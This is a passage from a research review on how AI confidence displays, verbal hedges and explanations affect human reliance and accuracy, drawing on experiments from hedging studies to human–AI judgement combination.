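| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every rate in the list is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase. "I am sure it's" scored 84% and "I'm sure it's" 88%, so small differences mean little. The drop to 4% is far too large to be chance. "I'm not sure" was also by far the most common hedge that chat models produced. If a model uses it for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, most readers will probably reject that answer.

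An experiment in September 2023 tested whether an AI's first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") affect people differently from impersonal ones ("It's unclear, but..."). The participants, 404 American online workers, answered eight yes/no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw responses adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw the responses without hedges. For the other two, half the responses opened with a hedge, which was first-person for one group and impersonal for the other. The fourth group had no AI.

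| Responses | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges went in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. Hedging helped because the AI was right only half the time on yes/no questions, which is no more accurate than a coin toss, so anything that made people rely on it less would raise their scores. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, and 93% of them reported using a web search, compared with 19% of those who saw responses without hedges. If the AI had been right nine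 times in ten, the same random hedges would probably have lowered accuracy.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted this design to numerical uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 graduates who did not have medical jobs eight questions of the same kind, along with GPT-4o mini's responses, four of which were correct. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole response, which the model gave when asked. The screen showed it as uncertainty, so a long red bar meant a doubtful answer.

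The percentage made no significant difference to agreement with the AI (65.7%, compared with 67.4% without it) or to accuracy (61.7%, compared with 65.7%). It did slightly lower people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. Each group gave only 384 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction. The researchers did not select responses for the quality of their percentages, because they wanted to test what models normally produce, so percentages that better separated right answers from wrong ones might have helped.

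Two other groups saw more detailed displays. One display marked words with a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability. This raised agreement with the AI to 73.0% but left accuracy at 64.8%. The other was a diagram of the argument with a percentage for each supporting or opposing point. People who saw the diagram opened the AI's links in an estimated 32% of cases, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less and were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues think that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. The model that wrote the answer also produced the numbers in all three displays, so people who read the diagram instead of a medical website lost an independent check on the answer.

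The numbers in each display were produced in a different way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the source. Neither this experiment nor the 2023 one tested percentages and verbal hedges on the same answers, so they don't show which works better.

Developers' published rules favour words over numbers. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, OpenAI asked models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. It ranked confident answers above hedged ones when they were right, and below them when they were wrong. It also preferred conversational wording to numbers unless the user asked for numbers. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, but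 does not ask for percentages.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

An explanation can give the reader an argument to check, which a percentage can't, but it can also persuade people of a wrong answer. Ruth Cohen and colleagues found signs of both effects in the three experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

The first, described earlier, revealed the AI's advice on visual puzzles in stages. The explanations did not improve accuracy, but they raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The percentages in the paper's appendix imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials analysed, or 52%, although participants were shown a figure of 76%. Accepting every answer would therefore have raised participants' accuracy by about two percentage points, not the 26 that the 76% figure suggests.

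The second experiment used harder puzzles of the same type, each with eight possible answers. The researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. One group worked without the AI and was right 24.6% of the time. Each of the other groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, or a probability for each of the eight options.

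A third experiment, with 80 students, used ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six. Every group saw ChatGPT-5's answer. One group saw only that, and the others also saw ChatGPT-5's own explanation, an explanation written by people, or ChatGPT-5's probability for each option. The table gives the main comparisons. "Corrected" means the student rejected a wrong answer from the AI and chose the right one.

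| Task and display | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

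On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80 wrong answers, while those who saw explanations corrected 13. The test across the four groups with AI help just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a small network trained on this kind of puzzle. The two systems fail on different puzzles, so Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each group to keep each system at six right out of ten. The gap in corrections could therefore be due to the system or the puzzles rather than to whether students saw probabilities or explanations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups.

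The logic questions gave the opposite result, and this time the difference in accuracy was well beyond chance. Students who saw the AI's explanation were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. Those who saw probabilities scored 13 points below the AI, mainly because they rejected nearly half of its right answers. The evidence that explanations helped people to correct errors is weaker. The paper reports identical test results for corrections and accuracy, which is probably a copying error, and a simple comparison of the counts suggests that the differences in corrections could be due to chance.

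One likely reason for the reversal is that ChatGPT-5's percentages were less useful than DCNet's for finding errors. DCNet often spread its probability over several options, so students could see when an answer was doubtful. ChatGPT-5 wrote its percentages on request and often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The explanations were probably also better suited to the logic questions, because students can check a sentence about an argument against the argument, but have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each option, which may have helped students notice a better answer.

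These results also conflict with those of Bansal and colleagues, who used questions from the same test and found no significant benefit from adding explanations to a displayed confidence. Those explanations came from people. When Cohen and colleagues showed some of them to students, the students were right only 55.5% of the time. This suggests that the effect came from ChatGPT-5's explanations in particular, but a study with 20 students per group and ten questions is too small to assume the same result elsewhere.

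The puzzle experiment also allows a direct comparison between showing people the AI's probabilities and using them to choose whose answer to accept. Before looking at how students had performed, the researchers fixed a rule that accepts the AI's answer if its top probability is more than ten percentage points above the second, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. When they applied it to the 20 students who had seen the probabilities, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The students had rejected many right answers that the probabilities supported. The rule restored 23 of these, but it also undid five cases in which students had corrected the AI. The students could therefore have got more help from the probabilities than they did, although the rule was never used live and relied on answers from students who had already seen the AI's advice.

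### Trivia teams that could mute their AI

The students in these experiments worked with one AI on ten questions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who worked with several AI systems over a tournament. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 that other people had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

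In one part of the game, a moderator reads out a question whose clues get steadily easier, and the first player to buzz answers it. An AI teammate can buzz on its own. A wrong answer shuts out the whole team and can lose it points, so the researchers let teams mute an AI for the rest of a game. Leaving an AI unmuted is therefore a form of delegation. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI.

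Teams mostly went by how the AI had performed recently. Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened without muting and found that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Those eight captured 79% of the gain available to a team that knew every answer in advance. But 73% of all muting decisions came later than the best moment, and only 9% came exactly at it.

In the other part of the game, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence number and an explanation from each of its two AIs, and then gave a final answer. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen. They kept that answer even though one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%.

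Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers, given after working with the two AIs, were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which AI to believe would have scored 77.6%. But the confidence numbers seem to have contributed little to the improvement. An experienced player watched the recordings and noted what each team had relied on when it revised its answer with the AIs' help. In 55% of the 682 such decisions counted in the appendix, the team adopted an answer that both AIs had given. In most of the rest, the team used its own knowledge of the subject. Teams relied on the confidence numbers in only 11 cases, and were right in six of them. The figures in the main text differ slightly but lead to the same conclusion.

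Eleven cases are too few to show how good the numbers were, but in a wider check of disagreements between players and AIs, choosing by confidence also did little better than chance. The AIs came from different builders and produced their confidence numbers in different ways, so 93% from one and 87% from another were not on the same scale. Players who paid little attention to the numbers were therefore probably right to do so. The study was observational, so it can't show how the same teams would have treated numbers on a common scale.

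Agreement between the AIs had much more influence. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to an AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the two disagreed. Teams were at risk when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. This happened 31 times, and teams kept the wrong answer in 20. Overall, when a team was wrong and could have got the right answer from an AI, it failed to do so only 3.9% of the time.

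The players also responded to the style of the explanations. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks was alone enough to predict, 70% of the time, which of two explanations a team would choose, but it only weakly predicted which answer was right. GPT-4o's rating of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, but it poorly predicted which explanations teams chose. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question both appealed to the players and tended to accompany right answers.

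With practice, teams got better at picking the right AI when their two AIs disagreed, from 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament. Unlike most participants in display experiments, they learned how each question turned out and saw the same AIs repeatedly.

### Agents that forecast their own success

Muting resembles deciding whether to hand a long task to an AI agent, as many people now do at work. An agent may edit files and run programs for hours before anyone sees the result. A software engineer would like to know its chance of success before she starts it, and whether that chance has fallen while it works.

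Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for this estimate before, during and after their tasks. The agents were overconfident at every stage. Some predicted 77% success but succeeded on only 22% of tasks, a gap about as wide as the one Khaitan and colleagues found with open mathematical conjectures. An engineer who trusted these agents' estimates and delegated every task rated above 50% would probably delegate most of her tasks and see nearly four in five fail.

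Having more information did not reliably improve the estimates. Forecasts made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made after it, though the differences were not always significant. One possible reason is that an agent reviewing its finished work also sees its own account of why the work is correct, which can persuade it as easily as any other reader. Asking the agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether it had succeeded, gave the best calibration.

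Another approach ignores the agent's self-assessment. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) collected confidence signals from every step of an agent's run, summarised how they changed, and trained a simple model to estimate the probability of success from that summary. Across eight benchmarks, it was better calibrated and better at separating successful runs from failed ones than the methods they compared it with. Like any recalibration, it needs past runs with known outcomes. It also needs a full run to analyse, so it can help an engineer decide whether to check the result but not whether to start the task.

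*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence during a run as the chance that the whole task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Confidence could instead mean the chance that the current step is right, but a long task usually has many possible routes, so it's often unclear what a right step would be. The paper also warns against pooling all steps of all tasks into one score. Suppose an agent reports 30% at every step of hard tasks and 90% at every step of easy ones. Its pooled AUROC could be very high even though its forecast never falls when a run starts going wrong, which is when a supervisor would most want to step in.

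No published experiment appears to have tested whether people delegate better, or intervene sooner, when they can see an agent's forecast of its own success.

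## Experiments that also measure the person's own confidence

When the insurance clerk disagrees with her AI assistant, she can weigh its confidence against her own. Most of the experiments described so far varied only the AI's confidence. Psychologists had already studied what happens when two people compare how sure they are, and their results help explain when this comparison works between a person and an AI.

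### Pairs of people

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested pairs of people on a visual task at the limit of what they could see. Two displays of six striped patches flashed one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each partner first chose alone which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer, and then both learned which display was right.

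The researchers measured each person's *sensitivity*, which is how steeply their choices change as the difference in contrast grows. In the first experiment, the 15 pairs had partners of similar sensitivity, and as pairs they were more sensitive than their better member. The model that best fitted the results assumes that partners share only their confidence. Suppose the true difference in contrast is *d* and each person perceives *d* plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Sensitivity *s* is then proportional to 1/σ. Confidence depends on the perceived difference divided by σ, so it consists of a signal of *d* × *s* plus noise of standard size. Adding two partners' confidence adds their signals but multiplies the noise by only √2, so the pair's sensitivity is

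(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

Two equal partners therefore do 41% better together than either does alone. If one partner is half as sensitive as the other, the pair still does 6% better than its better member, but if one is a fifth as sensitive, the pair does 15% worse. The pair breaks even when the weaker partner is about 41% as sensitive as the stronger. Below that, working together hurts performance because the sum gives both partners' confidence equal weight, although the weaker partner's contains less signal and just as much noise. If the partners could also share how reliable their own eyesight was, they could reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never worse than the better member alone.

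To test this, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one partner's displays on some trials. On those trials, pairs did not reliably outperform their better member, and most pairs whose members' sensitivities differed by more than the break-even ratio did worse. Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who could talk still outperformed their better member when they were never told the right answers, but pairs who were told the answers and could share only their choices did not. A clerk and an AI that compared confidence without knowing which of them was usually right would presumably face the same limit.

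Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, removed the conversation. People did the same task alone and rated their confidence, and he paired them afterwards for analysis. For each question, he took the more confident member's answer. He first rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread, because some people give higher numbers than others whatever they know. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* also notes that the same stated confidence can mean very different degrees of uncertainty in different people.

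He then applied the rule to questions about which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, including many that most people get wrong. The table gives the share of right answers. "Better" and "worse" refer to accuracy over the whole task.

| Questions | Better member | Worse member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 67.8% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
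| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

On the patches, choosing the more confident answer was more accurate than the better member in 18 of 19 pairs, and choosing the most confident of three people's answers was more accurate still, at 71.9%. On questions that most people answer wrongly, choosing the more confident answer was less accurate than the worse member.

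Koriat's explanation is that confidence follows how popular an answer is, not whether it is right. People answer a question by recalling what they know about it, and they feel sure when most of that points the same way. Since they draw on much the same knowledge, the answer most people choose is also the one they hold most confidently. So when two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, because most people choose Sydney. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) states the same principle for two-option questions in general.

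The rule still helps on an ordinary mix of questions, because most people are right about most things. It would help more if someone could spot the misleading questions beforehand. The magazine The Psychologist reported that Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel saw this as an important open question. It also matters for language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Byun and Wilder found that the models' errors correlate with people's, so a question that makes the clerk confidently wrong may well do the same to her AI assistant.

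### Estimating who is more likely to be right

People who feel sure of their own answer are less likely to adopt the AI's answer. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people label distorted photographs and rate their own confidence as low, medium or high before seeing advice from one of three AIs. The more confident people were at first, the less often they changed their answer.

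Half the participants saw only the AI's top choice. The others saw its confidence in all 16 possible labels as shades of green. When the AI was more accurate than people, the shading raised the odds of a right final answer by 14%. When it was less accurate, the shading lowered them by 23%, and when its accuracy was similar, the shading made no clear difference. The least accurate AI was also the worst calibrated, so its shading may have misled people. The experiment can't separate the effect of low accuracy from that of poor calibration, or the effect of seeing the AI's confidence from that of seeing its other candidates.

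A person who follows either their own judgement or the AI's, whichever is more confident, needs their confidence to reflect their chance of being right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, found no significant relation between confidence and that chance in a small pilot study, so they estimated the chance from each participant's earlier judgements instead. They used the income task from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with five facts per profile. Each participant judged 20 profiles alone. A program fitted a set of if-then rules to those judgements, and the participant corrected any rule that looked wrong. For each new profile, the program found the ten most similar profiles with known incomes and based its estimate on how many of them the participant's rules would get right.

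Less similar profiles count for less. A profile at distance *D* from the new one gets the weight *w* = 2/(2 + *D*), and the estimate is the average over the ten profiles of

*w* × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 50%.

If all ten are at distance 2, every weight is one half, so a profile the rules get right contributes 75% and one they get wrong contributes 25%. Eight right out of ten then gives an estimate of 65% rather than 80%, because the evidence comes from profiles that are only moderately similar.

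In a test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 81% of their later judgements. For profiles that only the person or only the AI got right, comparing the two estimates identified which of them was right 76% of the time. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% identified the right one 67% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then built three interfaces that used these estimates and tested them with 289 people and an AI that was right on 70% of profiles. *Direct display* showed both estimates and stated which party was more likely to be right. *Adaptive workflow* made people answer first when they had the higher estimate, and otherwise showed the AI's answer from the start. *Adaptive recommendation* always showed which facts had influenced the AI, but hid its answer when the person had the higher estimate.

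| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% |

The best of the new interfaces produced about one more right answer in 20 than showing the AI's confidence alone, and only that difference was statistically significant. The improvement came from people being less inclined to agree with the AI when it was wrong. The estimates may have helped by picking out the right cases, but the experiment can't show how much they contributed, because two of the interfaces also made people think for themselves more often and no group gave its own answer first on every profile.

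Many users of direct display didn't accept the system's estimates of their own ability. Fourteen of the 59 doubted that the system could estimate it, and 15 ignored the estimates. Nineteen used them as intended, following whichever had the higher number, themselves or the AI. Adaptive workflow partly avoids this problem because it uses the estimate without showing it, and people found it more acceptable.

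### Training people to judge their own confidence

The alternative is to make the person's own confidence rating more accurate. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) first tested 94 people on the income task. Those with poorly calibrated self-confidence made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ability probably explains part of this, because someone who is bad at the task and doesn't know it will have a large calibration error and also make more mistakes, whatever the AI advises.

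A second study compared three kinds of training in 241 people who worked without an AI:

- One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence.
- Another bet up to ten coins on each answer.
- A third first practised on 20 profiles, learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had fitted, and then saw a chart of their record.

All three groups were more accurate than an untrained group, but only the first and third were better calibrated. The first group also found the work more demanding. The untrained group had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the first and third groups rated theirs.

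In the final study, 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half of them first had the practice with feedback. Those who did were better calibrated and more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but accepted about as many of its wrong ones. They also made more mistakes than the untrained group when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated AI gives some answers of both kinds, and people who take both its confidence and their own into account will be misled by them.

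The trained group's final answers were more accurate, but the training may have helped mainly by giving them practice at the task. Before seeing any advice, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Advice did not significantly improve their accuracy, and in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the two groups were about equally accurate. A fairer test would give both groups the same 20 practice profiles with the right answers, but give only one group feedback on its confidence.

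### Self-confidence that moves towards the AI's

Jingshu Li's team, which ran the city photograph experiments, found that a person's confidence doesn't stay separate from the AI's, although all these methods treat it as a separate source of information. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people judged 120 income profiles in three stages of 40, working alone in the first stage, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, and its average confidence was 80.4%. In every stage, people gave their own answer and confidence before seeing anything from the AI.

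For each person and stage, the researchers measured the gap between average self-confidence and 80.4%. The gap narrowed when the AI was introduced. It widened slightly after the AI was removed, but stayed narrower than at the start. The change was 0.42 standard deviations in the second stage and 0.30 in the third, which is small to medium by convention. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not raise everyone's confidence.

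A third of the participants received the AI's output as advice and made the final decision. For another third, the program chose between the participant's answer and the AI's by taking the more confident one. The rest only watched the AI decide. The drift did not differ significantly among the three groups, so an AI's confidence can apparently influence people even when they don't use it.

Half of each group learned after every profile whether they had been right, which weakened the drift. With feedback, the gap in the third stage no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start, while without feedback most of the change remained. Feedback shows people their own accuracy, which is a better basis for their confidence than the AI's number.

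People's accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 people were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse. Before the AI was introduced, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards, the correlation was not significant, though the original one was so weak that its disappearance could be partly due to chance.

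The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, and no group whose AI had a different average confidence, so some of the change may have come from people growing familiar with the task. An AI that averaged 65% confidence would be a good test, since most people would have to become less sure to match it.

Drift causes problems for any rule that compares the person's confidence with the AI's. Suppose the insurance company sends each claim to whoever is more confident. On 100 claims, the clerk reports 55% and the AI 65%, and both numbers are calibrated. The AI gets the claims and is right on 65. If months of working with a confident AI raise the clerk's numbers by 12 points without making her more accurate, she reports 67%, gets the claims herself and is right on 55. The company can correct a steady shift like this if it has recent outcomes, but a record from before the AI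 was introduced would mislead it. If drift pulls clerks' numbers towards one common value, it also shrinks the differences between clerks, which makes it harder to tell whose confidence to trust.

It also matters whether people report their confidence before or after seeing the AI's. When Li and colleagues' participants received advice, their confidence in their first answers differed from the AI's by 7.9 points on average, and their confidence in their final decisions differed by 3.0 points. The later number already reflects the AI's opinion, so a program that combines it with the AI's confidence counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the clerk is 60% sure of "yes" and the AI is 80% sure, their evidence is independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The combined odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or 86%. If the clerk sees the AI's number, sensibly moves to 86%, and the program then multiplies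 her odds by the AI's again, the result is 24 to 1, or 96%.

Recording self-confidence first prevents this double counting, but the clerk's confidence can still drift because what she has seen on earlier claims affects her confidence in the next one. Li and colleagues' participants always answered first, and their confidence still shifted. Regular feedback on the clerk's own accuracy should help more, if the company can provide it.

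### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes the most useful answer a person can give is "I don't know", because it lets an office pass the case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how an AI's answer affects this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

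The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. If the AI had usually been right, it would have made sense to take its answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments therefore can't show how often AI advice does harm in general, and it remains untested whether good advice makes people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree.

In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could ask it. The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Half the participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

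| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers they would have given alone. Money made them consult the AI a little less and improved their accuracy, but they still seldom declined to answer. Under these payment rules, people in the third experiment would have lost about 1 cent per question on average without the AI and about 6 cents with it.

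Only the third experiment measured confidence, in 812 people. Without stakes, average confidence was 30% for people working alone and 76% for those with the AI. With stakes, it was 38% and 74%. The difference can't be explained much by fewer people declining to answer when they had the AI, although those who decline presumably report low confidence. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero, the remaining answers in the group without AI or stakes would have averaged only about 36%.

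The people who worked alone were, on average, 30% confident and 28% accurate. With the AI, they were 76% confident and 10% accurate. The AI displayed no percentage, so a plain answer was enough to raise confidence and lower accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether a low confidence number beside the answer would have brought back some of the "I don't know" responses. Until someone tests this, a company that wants to know which claims its clerks can't judge should ask them before the AI's answer appears.

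### A card game with adjustable alignment

The experiments so far judge the AI's confidence and the person's confidence separately. Human-alignment concerns the relationship between them: the outcome should never become less likely when both rise. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* used a card game to vary how well the two aligned while the AI stayed calibrated. Of the 703 people recruited, about 400 took part in the comparison, in four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI.

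In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The game drew one card from the whole pile, and the player guessed its colour and gave the chance that it was red. The player then saw the AI's figure for the same chance, could revise both answers, and won or lost a point worth 12 pence.

The AI was calibrated by construction. Each figure it could show was the average share of red cards in two equally common piles, one redder than the figure and one less red. The researchers varied the alignment by changing which 21 cards the player saw. For example, the AI might show 60% both for a pile with 49 red cards (75%) and for one with 29 (45%). One group saw a fair sample, which would typically contain 16 reds from the first pile and 9 from the second. In the least aligned group, the selection favoured black cards from the redder pile and red cards from the other,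 so players would typically see about 11 reds from the first pile and 15 from the second. At the same AI figure, they would therefore be surer of red when red was less likely. For a third group, the selection had the opposite bias, which exaggerated the difference between the piles.

The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the least aligned group, 0.06 in the group with fair samples and 0.10 in the group with exaggerated ones. The researchers scored each final guess by whether it matched the majority colour of the pile, which was the best possible guess, so that luck in the draw did not count. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the two better aligned groups ended on the best guess more often than the least aligned group, by at least 15 in every 100 such rounds. They had a clear advantage only in those rounds.

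The example shows a likely reason. A player in the least aligned group who sees 15 reds from the 45% pile guesses red, and the AI's 60% also favours red, so nothing on the screen suggests a mistake. In the better aligned groups, the AI's number contradicted bad first guesses more often, but it also misled some players whose first guess had been good. The best possible score for a player who responded sensibly to both numbers was nearly the same in every group, so alignment helped mainly by bringing players closer to that score.

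This manipulation changed the player's evidence. A developer can change only the AI's numbers, which is what the fourth group tested. These players saw the same misleading samples as the least aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for four levels of player confidence. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of rounds in which players ended on the best guess rose by only 0.02, or about half a round in a 24-round game. The evidence for an improvement was very strong when the first guess had been good, but when it had been bad, the odds that recalibration helped at all were about 2.6 to 1.

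The researchers expect a larger gain from finer recalibration with more data. They already had about 6,200 rounds for 20 cells, and they used the true share of red cards in each pile. A hospital doing the same would know only whether each patient turned out to be ill, so it would need many more cases to estimate each cell as precisely.

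## Studies that use confidence to combine answers or assign cases

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. In the studies in this section, a rule combines the person's and the AI's answers or assigns each case to one of them, so people can answer without seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then test many rules on one set of recorded answers without collecting new ones.

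### When a human and an AI beat two humans or two AIs

A human–AI pair may beat a single human simply because combining two answers is usually more accurate than using one, and not because the AI judges differently from a person. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) set a harder test, requiring the human–AI pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs.

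In one study, 145 people labelled photographs distorted by visual noise, choosing among 16 objects such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same photographs. The people worked alone and never saw the classifiers' answers. The researchers then calculated what each possible pair would have answered.

Their model gives each member of a pair a hidden score for every label. The right label tends to score higher than the others by an amount *d*, measured in standard deviations of the noise in the scores. If ρ is the correlation between the two members' noise on the same photograph, a pair that weighs its members as well as possible has a combined *d* of

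√((*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2ρ*d*₁*d*₂)/(1 − ρ²)).

If the two members' errors are uncorrelated, this equals √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²), the same limit that the human partners in Bahrami and colleagues' study could reach if they knew how reliable each of them was. For two equally good members it simplifies to *d* × √(2/(1 + ρ)), so the second member adds more when their errors are less correlated.

The overlap was much smaller between a human and an AI than between two humans or two AIs. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for a human and an AI, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two AIs to work out when human–AI pairs should outperform the other pairs. If all of them are equally good alone, adding a second AI to an AI raises *d* by 8%, adding a second human to a human raises it by 11%, and pairing a human with an AI raises it by 23%.

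The advantage disappears if one member is much weaker than the other. With these correlations, the formula implies that a second human is a better partner for a human once the AI's *d* falls below about 79% of the human's, and that a second AI is a better partner for an AI once the human's *d* falls below about 72% of the AI's. If human and AI errors were uncorrelated, these limits would drop to 48% and 41%. In the recorded answers, human–AI pairs also beat same-type pairs when the two members had similar accuracy. Pairs of a human and AlexNet, the oldest classifier, did not always beat two humans because AlexNet was too inaccurate.

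Steyvers and colleagues also measured what the human's confidence and the AI's confidence each contributed. The table gives the accuracy of human–AI pairs, averaged over the five classifiers, on photographs not used to fit the model.

| Confidence used | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| AI's only | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Human's only | 91.1% | 70.1% |
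| Neither | 90.1% | 67.4% |

The AI's confidence improved the combined answers more than the human's did, probably because the classifiers gave a probability for each of the 16 labels, while the humans gave one of three ratings for a single label. Adding the human's confidence to a combination that already used the AI's gained only half a point to one point, but asking people how sure they are takes almost no effort.

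All four rows include a correction for the objects each party tended to mix up. Without that correction or any information about confidence, accuracy on the noisiest photographs was 63.6%. A program that has only two conflicting labels can do little except follow whichever party is usually better, so 63.6% is probably close to what the better party scored alone. If so, the full combination scored about 11 points higher than the better party.

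### Learning how much weight each party deserves

Steyvers and colleagues' model is slow to compute and hard to extend beyond two members. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome. For a question with two options, the combined log-odds of the first option are

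β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂.

Each *x* is one member's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. The program fits the weights β to past cases with known answers. The log-odds rule is the special case in which each *x* is a calibrated log-odds, β₀ is zero and both other weights are 1. A member whose confidence is a poor guide to who is right gets a weight near zero, and two members who make the same mistakes split the weight.

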